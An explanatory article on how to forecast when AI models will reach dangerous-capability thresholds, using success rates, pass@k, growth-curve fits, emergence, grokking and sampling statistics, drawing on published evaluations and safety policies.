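# Predicting when an AI model will cross a dangerous capability threshold: success rates on a log scale and sudden gains

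## Success rates, thresholds and the forecasting problem

The companies that build the largest AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or copying itself to other machines. Many have published policies that name the levels of ability at which they will tighten security or hold back a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the research organisation METR, which designs such tests, lists twelve of these policies, the first from September 2023. Safeguards take time to prepare, so developers need to estimate in advance when a model will reach one of these levels. The most direct evidence is how often earlier models succeeded at the relevant tasks.

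Suppose a model completes a dangerous test task, such as breaking into a practice network, in 1 of 100 attempts, and its successor does so in 10 of 100. The company must now predict whether the next model will do it reliably. If the success rate rises by another nine percentage points, the next model should succeed in about 19 of 100 attempts, but if it rises tenfold again, the model should hardly ever fail. Both forecasts fit the two results, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the growth curve.

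Nick Joseph, head of training at the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in May 2024 that raising a model's success rate from 10% to 70% is often easier than raising it from 0% to 10%. His reason was that once a model sometimes succeeds, its trainers can reward the successes, which makes them more frequent. He gave this as a rule of thumb, without data.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

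The *success rate*, written p, is the share of independent attempts at a task that a model completes: 0.01 for the older model in the example, 0.1 for the newer. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes pass@1 the ordinary success rate. If every attempt has the same chance p, whatever happened in the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The older model, at 1%, therefore has a pass@100 of about 63%. The newer one reaches 65% with only ten attempts.

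The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which evaluators count each check on a program as a separate attempt at writing it, although the program is only one attempt however many checks it undergoes.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied pass@k to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software, on 164 programming problems. They did not put a measured p straight into the formula above, because that gives a biased estimate. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and worked out what share of all possible groups of k samples would include at least one correct sample:

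pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For one success in 100 attempts this gives a pass@10 of exactly 10%.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. If the success rate had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 samples each would have solved nearly all of them. But the rates varied widely. Three example problems from Chen and colleagues had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The same average can therefore arise in very different ways. A model that scores 10% might have a one in ten chance of solving each task, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Repeated attempts would help only in the first case.

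Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the checks, that sample was correct for 44.5% of the problems. An intruder finds out at once whether a break-in succeeded, but someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may not, so a high pass@100 helps that person much less.

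### Why percentages hide early progress

On a chart ten centimetres tall that runs from 0% to 100%, a success rate of 0.1% sits 0.1 millimetres above the bottom, 1% sits one millimetre above it, and 10% sits one centimetre above it. The plotted line is thick enough to hide the step from 0.1% to 1%. If three successive models have these success rates, a reader of the chart will probably conclude that little is happening, although the third model succeeds a hundred times as often as the first.

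On a *log scale*, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1% is as far from 10% as 10% is from 100%. This makes early progress visible, but a log scale has no zero, so a model that failed every attempt cannot be plotted. *Log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, stretch both ends of the range. A 50% success rate has log-odds of zero, and the step from 90% to 99% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

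| Success rate | Height on a 10 cm chart | Logarithm (base 10) | Log-odds | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 mm | −3.00 | −6.91 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1 mm | −2.00 | −4.60 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10 mm | −1.00 | −2.20 | 65.1% |
| 50% | 50 mm | −0.30 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90 mm | −0.05 | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99 mm | −0.004 | 4.60 | over 99.9% |

The upper end matters because harmful projects usually have many steps. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes all ten in about 35% of attempts; at 99% per step, it does so in about 90%. On a log scale, the two per-step rates are almost indistinguishable. The newer model in the example is also only one more increment from 100% on a log scale, but infinitely far from it in log-odds.

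### What the rate is measured against

To see a trend in success rates, forecasters have to plot them against something, such as calendar time or *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations for the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and about 3.1 × 10^23 for the version with 175 billion. They warn that no single number captures scale. DeepMind's models Chinchilla and Gopher, for example, used similar amounts of compute, though Chinchilla had only a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

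*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and Joseph named this problem first when Wiblin asked for his biggest reservation about Anthropic's safety policy. When METR tested an early GPT-4, the model was bad at using web pages, but the testers expected better software to fix this soon. So a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking on request under fixed rules, and the testers watched where the model failed next. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described this method to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024).

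A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. One of Joseph's examples was a model with which a non-expert could make a weapon that kills many people as easily as an expert could. A *warning level* is a lower test result, set in advance, that triggers action before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's warning tests at the time included copying a model to an undefended machine, which is much easier than spreading across the internet while people try to stop it. The distance between the warning level and the threshold is the *safety buffer*. Companies use different terms. Google DeepMind (2024) calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* calls the warning level an "alert threshold".

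### Three meanings of crossing a threshold

When someone says a model has crossed a threshold, they may mean that it reached a certain score on a test, that it can now do the dangerous task in the real world, or that its developer has formally declared that the model has reached the threshold. These events can come months apart and in almost any order.

Barnes described a chain of steps between a model's ability and its score. Evaluators begin with a story of how something very bad might happen. They work out what the model would have to do in that story, turn those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly, and then replace these with shorter and cheaper tasks. Each step can leave something out. For example, an AI that spreads by itself might need to rent servers from criminals, and evaluators can't let a model do that in a test. Barnes also pointed out that medical and legal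 examinations predict competence far better in humans than in models, which can pass them long before they could do the job.

The error can run the other way too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, separate a model's true level of danger, y_t, from the highest level that any test has detected. They assume that a test for a danger beyond the model's true level always fails, so the detected level is a lower bound. They then describe the quality of the tests by a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which testing picks up a danger of level u. If the threshold is y*, the probability that the tests have noticed the crossing is

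1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

With a constant sensitivity of 1 per unit of danger, an AI model one unit past the threshold has a 63% chance of having set off the alarm, and one two units past it has an 86% chance. The alarm therefore tends to come late, and later still if the tests are weaker near the threshold. This calculation does not allow for false alarms, but Barnes's remark about examinations gives a reason to expect some. A score is a lower bound on danger only if the test is at least as hard as the real activity.

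People deciding whether to declare that a model has crossed a threshold weigh its scores together with other evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Neither statement reports a particular score or claims a proven ability, but the label still has consequences under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

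A model's test score can also pass the limit without the company declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. Joseph explained that if a model passed Anthropic's warning tests but still seemed clearly incapable of the real danger, the company might go to its board and write better tests. That may be the right response to a bad test, but it means a forecaster could predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the declaration.

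### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast that people can check specifies a quantity, a level, a date or an amount of compute, a probability and the conditions of testing. "The next model will probably be dangerous at hacking" is too vague to check. A made-up forecast with all five elements is "The first model that this company trains with ten times the compute of its current one will complete the practice intrusion in at least 50 of 100 attempts, with the standard tools and two hours per attempt; probability 60%." If any of these elements is missing, two people can look at the same result and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

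The hardest part is choosing the right quantity to forecast. Barnes wanted a "smooth y-axis" of danger, on which a one-point gain near the bottom relates in some regular way to a one-point gain near the top. She said nearly anything could then go on the horizontal axis: time, training compute, effort spent on elicitation, or results on some easier test. Researchers can already forecast very accurately how well a larger model will predict web text, but this is of limited use here because nobody knows how that quantity relates to risk.

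The success rate used as a threshold should reflect what the danger requires. Wiblin asked why Anthropic's policy set its warning threshold at about 50% on some tasks. Joseph replied that a model would probably need a much higher rate to chain the tasks together and spread despite resistance, so 50% was the cautious choice. The forecast dates for reaching 50% and 99% can be a whole generation of models apart, or only a few weeks of extra training.

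Whether a forecast should give a date or an amount of compute depends on who will use it. A company about to start an expensive training run wants to know what the run will produce, and because it chooses the compute itself, a forecast in terms of compute is more useful to it. A hospital or a power company that must repair its software needs a date.

Joseph observed that "a 20% chance" is far more informative than "probably won't", which could mean anything from 0% to 50%. He added that listeners tend to assume more calculation went into a number than actually did. That is a fair worry, but a stated probability at least lets someone score the forecaster later.

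The test conditions need as much care as the threshold level, because a model's success rate depends on them. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Hints also change the rate. Barnes proposes developing prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measuring on another, so that the result does not reflect how well the testers tailored the prompts and tools to a particular task.

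### Two kinds of sudden gain

All of this assumes that success rates rise detectably before they become high. An *emergent ability* is one on which smaller models score near zero or chance, larger models score well above that, and the improvement could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In an example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication across several orders of magnitude of training compute, before the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

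If dangerous abilities arrive this suddenly, testers won't see the sequence in the opening example. They will record zero successes in successive models until one has the ability, so a warning level set at 10% will trigger too late. A success rate that looks close to zero on a percentage chart may hide a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which is one reason researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes them as hard to predict from smaller models.

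*Grokking* is a sudden rise in a network's performance on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In the best-known case, reported in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network learned division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). It had almost perfect accuracy on its training examples within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well on unseen examples.

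Grokking creates a forecasting problem within a single training run. The grokking network would have kept failing a capability test for tens of thousands of steps after it seemed to have nothing left to learn, so if a developer tests a half-trained model and finds no dangerous capability, that result may not hold for the finished model. However, the network was tiny, with about 400,000 parameters, and was trained on an artificial problem. Power and colleagues also found that the delay mostly went away when they supplied more training data.

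## What a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 implies under different growth curves

Even if a success rate rises smoothly, without the sudden jumps of grokking, many curves pass through the two results in the opening example, 1% for the older model and 10% for the newer. The three below give very different forecasts. A *step* is the distance between the two models, either in time (say six months) or as a multiple of training compute (say tenfold).

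On the *exponential curve*, the success rate p multiplies by ten at every step, so its logarithm rises by a constant amount.

On the *logistic curve*, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. The odds, p/(1 − p), rise elevenfold from 1/99 for the older model to 1/9 for the newer one, so each further step also multiplies them by eleven. The success rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

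On the *square-root curve*, the success rate at each step is the square root of the rate before it. The rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the next value is the square root of 0.1. Taking the square root of the success rate p halves −ln p (its natural logarithm with the minus sign removed), which falls from 4.605 at 1% to 2.303 at 10%.

| | Exponential: log₁₀ p rises by 1 | Logistic: odds multiply by 11 | Square-root: −ln p halves |
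|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | −2, so p = 1% | 1/99, so p = 1% | 4.605, so p = 1% |
| Newer model | −1, so p = 10% | 1/9, so p = 10% | 2.303, so p = 10% |
| One step later | 0, so p = 10⁰ = 100% | 11/9 = 1.222; 1.222/2.222 = 55% | 1.151; e^−1.151 = 32% |
| Two steps later | 1, so p = 10¹ = 1,000%: impossible | 121/9 = 13.44; 13.44/14.44 = 93% | 0.576; e^−0.576 = 56% |
| Three steps later | – | 1,331/9 = 147.9; 147.9/148.9 = 99.3% | 0.288; e^−0.288 = 75% |

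The next model therefore succeeds every time, slightly more than half the time, or about one time in three, depending on the growth curve. The same formulas give the number of steps from the newer model to a chosen success rate.

| Level | Exponential | Logistic | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | log₁₀(50/10) = 0.70 | 2.197/2.398 = 0.92 | log₂(2.303/0.693) = 1.73 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.83 | 4.45 |
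| 99% | 1.00 | 2.83 | 7.84 |

In the logistic column, 2.197 is the distance in log-odds from 10% to 50%, and 2.398 (the natural logarithm of 11) is the distance from 1% to 10%. If the two models came out six months apart, a 50% success rate is about four, five and a half or ten months away, depending on the curve. A 99% rate is six months, seventeen months or almost four years away. So the choice of curve matters much more to someone worried about a long operation that needs near-perfect reliability than to someone whose warning threshold is 50%.

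### Processes that would produce each curve

A success rate can't keep growing exponentially as it nears 100%, and the growth becomes hard to sustain before then. Each tenfold rise adds nine times the current rate. From 10%, that is 90 percentage points, so every attempt that used to fail would have to succeed. From 20%, it would be 180 points, but only 80 points of failures remain.

A process can still follow the exponential curve for a while. For example, a model that has to guess a password and can narrow the possibilities down to 100 succeeds once in 100 attempts. A successor that narrows them down to ten succeeds once in ten, and one that narrows them down to a single candidate always succeeds. Growth then stops abruptly because there are no more possibilities to rule out.

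Logistic growth slows gradually instead, because the gain at any moment is proportional to p(1 − p), the share of successes times the share of failures. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, illustrates this with the total number of cases in an epidemic. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, and the logistic is the usual one.) Cases multiply while nearly everyone is healthy, then level off as fewer people are left to infect. A success rate can also follow this curve without anything spreading. If a model's ability rises steadily, luck varies between attempts, and an attempt succeeds whenever ability plus luck exceeds the task's difficulty, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is exactly logistic if luck has one particular bell-shaped distribution.

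The square-root curve suits tasks in which many small decisions must all be right. With 100 such decisions, an error rate of 4.5% per decision gives a success rate of 1%. Halving the error rate to about 2.3% gives 10%, and halving it again gives 32%. Progress on this curve slows earlier because each halving of the error rate adds less to the success rate once most attempts succeed.

Joseph's rule of thumb is that going from 10% to 70% is often easier than going from 0% to 10%. If "easier" means "takes fewer steps", the rule holds on the exponential curve when the starting rate is below 1.4%, and on the logistic curve when it is below about 0.5%. On the square-root curve, it holds only when the starting rate is lower than one success in almost three million attempts. Taking the rule literally therefore means leaning towards one of the faster curves. However, Joseph was talking about how hard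 trainers have to work, which may not match the time or compute on a forecaster's chart.

### How many more measurements would tell the curves apart

Each of these curves has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate of growth, so all three can fit any two points perfectly. One more exact measurement would be enough to tell them apart, but where it falls matters a lot.

| Position of the extra measurement | Exponential | Logistic | Square-root |
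|---|---|---|---|
| One step before the older model | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Halfway between the two models | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Half a step after the newer model | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| One step after the newer model | 100% | 55% | 32% |

An older model can still identify the square-root curve, but it takes many attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the model should succeed about ten times under the exponential curve, nine times under the logistic and once under the square-root. A model halfway between the two models is a poor choice. For the gap between curves to be at least twice the typical chance error of the measurement, distinguishing the exponential from the square-root curve there takes nearly 3,000 attempts, and distinguishing the exponential from the logistic takes about 200,000.

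About 400 attempts on a model half a step beyond the newer one would distinguish the exponential from the logistic. If the newer model used ten times the compute of the older one, the half-step model would use 3.2 times the compute of the newer one. A developer can train that model before committing to the full next step, and testing it is probably the most useful extra measurement the developer can make. All of these attempt counts assume that the original rates of 1% and 10% are exact, but a rate estimated from a single success in 100 attempts is not.

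A logistic curve is hard to identify from data at only one end of its range. At low success rates, 1 − p is close to 1, so odds and probabilities are nearly equal and the logistic is nearly exponential. Near 100%, it resembles the square-root curve because the failure rate on both shrinks by a constant factor per step. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) derives this behavior near 100% for a logistic in the logarithm of compute, where the failure rate approaches a power law, a constant times compute raised to a fixed negative power. A forecaster therefore needs points from the bottom and middle of the range to tell exponential from logistic, and from the bottom and top to tell logistic from square-root.

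### Ceilings below 100%

The curves so far can all rise to 100%. In practice, success may level off below that because the test contains broken tasks or the training method stops producing improvements. A logistic curve with a ceiling L uses p/(L − p) in place of the odds p/(1 − p). Two measurements aren't enough to determine the ceiling, but the forecast depends on it. With a ceiling of 50%, the next equal step after 10% gives a success rate of 38%. With a ceiling of 20%, p/(L − p) goes from 1/19 to 1 to 19, and the next success rate is 19%, the same as adding nine percentage points again.

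Even a third measurement can fail to show which curve is right. Suppose the third model scores 32%, as on the square-root curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 38.5% also passes through 1%, 10% and 32%. The fourth model would score 56% on the square-root curve but 38% on the logistic curve. So if the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster needs at least two more measurements, and the second must be high enough that the curve has started to bend.

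A fitted ceiling can be badly wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a training run whose performance levelled off near 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A power-law curve fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 hours of processor time gave a ceiling of 1.0, and starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. A sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. This favours the sigmoid, at least for that kind of training, but the data already included much of the stretch where performance levelled off.

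The other case erred towards pessimism. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted success rates on school mathematics problems for Pythia, a family of openly available models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their formula is

−ln p = E₀ + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E₀, A and α are numbers to fit. E₀ is the part that no amount of compute removes. For single attempts it came out at about 2, which corresponds to a ceiling of e^−2, or 13.5%. With that E₀, the step after 1% and 10% gives only 13%, where the plain square-root curve gives 32%. But the ceiling belonged to those models and the way they were trained, not to the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 92% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, though OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its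 training data.

### What an average hides

Published charts usually show success rates averaged over many tasks, and the rates on individual tasks can differ widely from the average, as they did with Codex. Suppose a benchmark of 100 tasks includes the dangerous one, the average success rate has risen from 1% to 10%, and nobody has looked at the dangerous task's results separately.

If every task has the same success rate, the newer model can already do the dangerous task with repeated attempts, and the curves above apply to it directly. If the model instead always solves ten of the hundred tasks and never solves the other ninety, there is a 90% chance that the dangerous task is among the ninety, assuming it is no harder than the others. In that case, the average measures how many tasks the models can solve so far. Each task's success rate jumps from 0% to 100%, and the average rises smoothly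 because the tasks vary in difficulty.

Suppose the average success rate follows the logistic curve, rising from 10% to 55% and then 93% over the next two steps. In the all-or-nothing case, a dangerous task that the newer model cannot do has an even chance of being solved at the next step, because 45 of the remaining 90 tasks will be solved then. If it is among the ten hardest, it will be solved only after the average passes 90%, about 1.8 steps away. With little extra work, evaluators can run the dangerous task itself several times and report its result separately.

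Averaging the logarithm of each task's success rate, p, would also reveal the difference. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on every task, the average of −ln p is 2.303. If it never solves ninety of the tasks, the average is infinite. OpenAI used this kind of average to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, and had to leave out problems that some of its models never solved. It also found that success on an individual problem occasionally fell as models grew, so the average can rise smoothly even if success on the task of concern does not.

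Most real benchmarks lie somewhere between the two extremes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here C_m is the model's capability rather than compute, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The more widely the tasks differ in difficulty, the smaller the slope and the more slowly the score climbs. A single task has no such spread, so its success rate may climb much more steeply than the average. If its log-odds rise four times as fast as the benchmark's, its success rate will go from 10% to 55% in a quarter of a step.

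Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability comes closer to modeling a single task, because it fits a logistic curve to each question, with its own difficulty and slope. This method requires published results for individual questions.

### Which curves fit real benchmark scores

Forecasters of benchmark scores mostly choose the logistic curve, or some other sigmoid, because its limits match those of the scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) points out that a weak model scores at chance and a strong one levels off at 100%, and a sigmoid has both limits. An exponential has no upper limit.

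The evidence for forecasting with a logistic curve comes mainly from Ho and colleagues, who fitted their formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. When capability rises in a straight line, the log-odds on each benchmark do too, which produces the logistic curve in the first table. But the line may not be quite straight, because Ho and colleagues found a possible acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024 when they added data from before 2023.

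They also tried a straight line that stays at 0% until a model is good enough and stops at 100%. It fitted about as well as the logistic, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. But the two curves give very different forecasts. If a score has risen from 1% to 10%, the next step of the same size takes it to 55% on the logistic and 19% on the straight line. Both curves had a root mean squared error of roughly ten percentage points, which is more than the entire rise from 1% to 10%, so the fits cannot show which curve is right at such low scores.

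Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide the best evidence for the square-root curve in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on twelve benchmarks, and fitted −ln p = A/C^α, the formula for Pythia without E₀. Under this formula, if a given multiple of compute raises success from 1% to 10%, it halves −ln p, and each further increase by that multiple halves it again. For held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute, the forecasts were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. A two-stage method, which first predicts the model's error on text and then converts it to a score with a logistic function, was off by 4.7 points. The two-stage method lets errors from its first stage grow in its second, so this comparison isn't quite a direct test of the two curves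 in the table.

The same experiments provide little evidence about scores near zero. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy, and they warn that fits at low compute are brittle. LBPP, a set of programming problems, is their benchmark closest to the opening example. The sizes of the errors imply that the held-out models scored around 11% on it. The formula's prediction was off by 13% of the score, while a curve with extra parameters was off by 7%. They don't explain why −ln p should follow a power law, so the explanation based on chains of small decisions remains a guess.

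Multiple-choice scores are first corrected by subtracting the score that guessing would earn and rescaling the rest. On a test with four options per question, a corrected rate of 1% is a raw score of 25.75%, and a corrected rate of 10% is a raw score of 32.5%. Early progress is even harder to notice in these raw scores than on the ten-centimetre chart.

Test scores that follow an S-shaped curve do not show that AI progress is slowing. The Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve and so, taken at face value, are evidence of slowing improvement. The essay also notes that the test's ceiling may explain the flattening. This objection is strong because, in the model of Ho and colleagues, a steady rise in capability always produces a score that flattens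 near 100%.

The ceiling is disputed only for measures without a fixed upper limit, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data up to November 2025 and placed its steepest point in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They concede that the data alone cannot rule out continued exponential growth. Their sigmoid minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominate the fit, whereas METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Similarly, a fit to the success rate p mostly reflects the high scores, while a fit to log p gives early progress much more weight.

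No published comparison has established which curve fits best below 10%. The choice between the exponential and the logistic hardly matters there because the two almost coincide, but the logistic is safer to extend because it cannot exceed 100%. It is an open question whether the square-root curve fits better there, and using it would change a forecast much more. Ho and colleagues warn that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks on which nearly all scores are low. Overestimating difficulty makes the forecast date too late, which is more dangerous than a date that is too early.

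Two real scores show how much the curves' forecasts can differ. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists 8% for GPT-5 nano and 19% for GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models. Their overall ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing set of results, are 138.8 and 142.0. The exponential curve through these two points reaches 50% at a rating of 145.5, the logistic at 146.6, the square-root curve at 148.5 and a straight line at 150.8. We can't use the index to tell which curve is right, because the index is itself based on a logistic fit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also reports some early progress on PutnamBench, a test of formal mathematical proofs, but not enough for a confident timeline.

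## Measuring rare successes by repeated sampling

With only 100 attempts per model, the measured success rates of 1% and 10% are rough estimates. A model with a true rate of 3% will succeed at most once in 100 attempts about a fifth of the time, so chance could easily make the older model's success rate look three times lower than it is.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For one success in 100 attempts, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a model at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once. For ten successes in 100, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%.

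A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task may still have the ability. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail all 100 about 5% of the time, so 3% is the usual upper limit on the rate. After n straight failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 straight failures to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

The newer model in the example is very probably better than the older one. If their true rates were equal, chance would split eleven successes at least as unevenly as ten to one only about 1% of the time. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, since the results are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 1.4-fold to more than 400-fold. This uncertainty greatly affects the forecast. If the older model's true rate is 3% and the newer one's is 10%, the next model on the logistic curve would score 29% rather than 55%.

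When successes are rare, the precision of the estimated success rate depends mainly on how many successes the tester has seen. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts and one success in 100 both give an estimate of 1%, but the interval for the first is much narrower, at 0.5% to 1.8%. PassUntil, a method for predicting larger models from smaller ones, therefore keeps sampling until it has collected a set number of successes.

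These intervals apply to repeated attempts at one task. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model succeeds every time at one task and never at the others, the interval for the share of such tasks that the model can do runs from 0.3% to 45%. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns that common methods of analysis overlook that attempts are grouped by task, and can make models look stronger or weaker than they are.

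### When a low success rate is already dangerous

If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. At a rate of 1% this is 69 attempts, and at 10% it is 7. For a 95% chance, the user needs 299 attempts or 29. The uncertainty in the success rate carries over to these numbers.

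| Test result | 95% interval for the success rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | below 3.0% | at least 24 |
| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 13 to about 2,700 |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 4 to 14 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 38 to 144 |

For someone who can easily make many attempts, an increase in a model's success rate from 1% to 10% mainly reduces the average number of attempts needed for one success from 100 to 10, so the older model, with its 1% success rate, may already be dangerous in their hands.

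However, attempts are often not independent. If a model misunderstands a task the same way every time, more attempts help much less than the formula predicts. An intruder's early failures may alert defenders, who then block later attempts. Dependence can also make success more likely, because a model that sees why its last attempt failed may do better on the next.

Recognising a success can be harder than producing one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answer 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 samples this rose to 98.4%. They then tried to pick out the correct answers without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer, which fails when correct answers are rare, or by having another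 model score each one. The best of these methods picked a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with 100 samples and only 41.4% with 10,000.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. Such errors matter most when success is rare. If a model truly succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the checker wrongly passes one failure in 1,000, there will be about ten false successes for every real one. Testers should therefore read the attempts that passed before reporting a very low success rate.

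### Why average success follows a power law

Brown and colleagues also measured how the average pass@k over a whole benchmark grows with the number of attempts. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small Google model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. That is an increase of more than 300 times, but if every problem had had a success rate of 0.02%, the model would have solved about 86% of them. For many models and tasks, a power law described the growth well:

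−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b)

where a and b are positive numbers to fit. The fit was not universal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed from it clearly on a set of formal proofs, and the Pythia models never solved a single one of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The power law looks odd at first because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. At a success rate of 10%, that chance is about 0.5% after 50 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

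Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success rates across problems. Let f(p) describe how common problems with success rate p are. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with the integral running from 0 to 1

When k is large, only problems with very small success rates contribute much, because the model has almost certainly solved the others. Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) near zero, for some constants C and b. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk) and extending the integral to infinity, which adds almost nothing, gives

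∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, whose value is fixed once b is known, so the average failure rate follows a power law in k. When failures are few, −ln(average pass@k) nearly equals the average failure rate, which gives the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted.

After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k and failed those with rates well below it. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average chance that a problem remains unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with the average success rate of 50% would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts.

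Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that the success rates have this kind of spread near zero. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems in the Pythia data and in data from attempts to make leading models answer 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was the only model in the second set that did not follow a power law. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in its average failure rate, which was faster than any power law.

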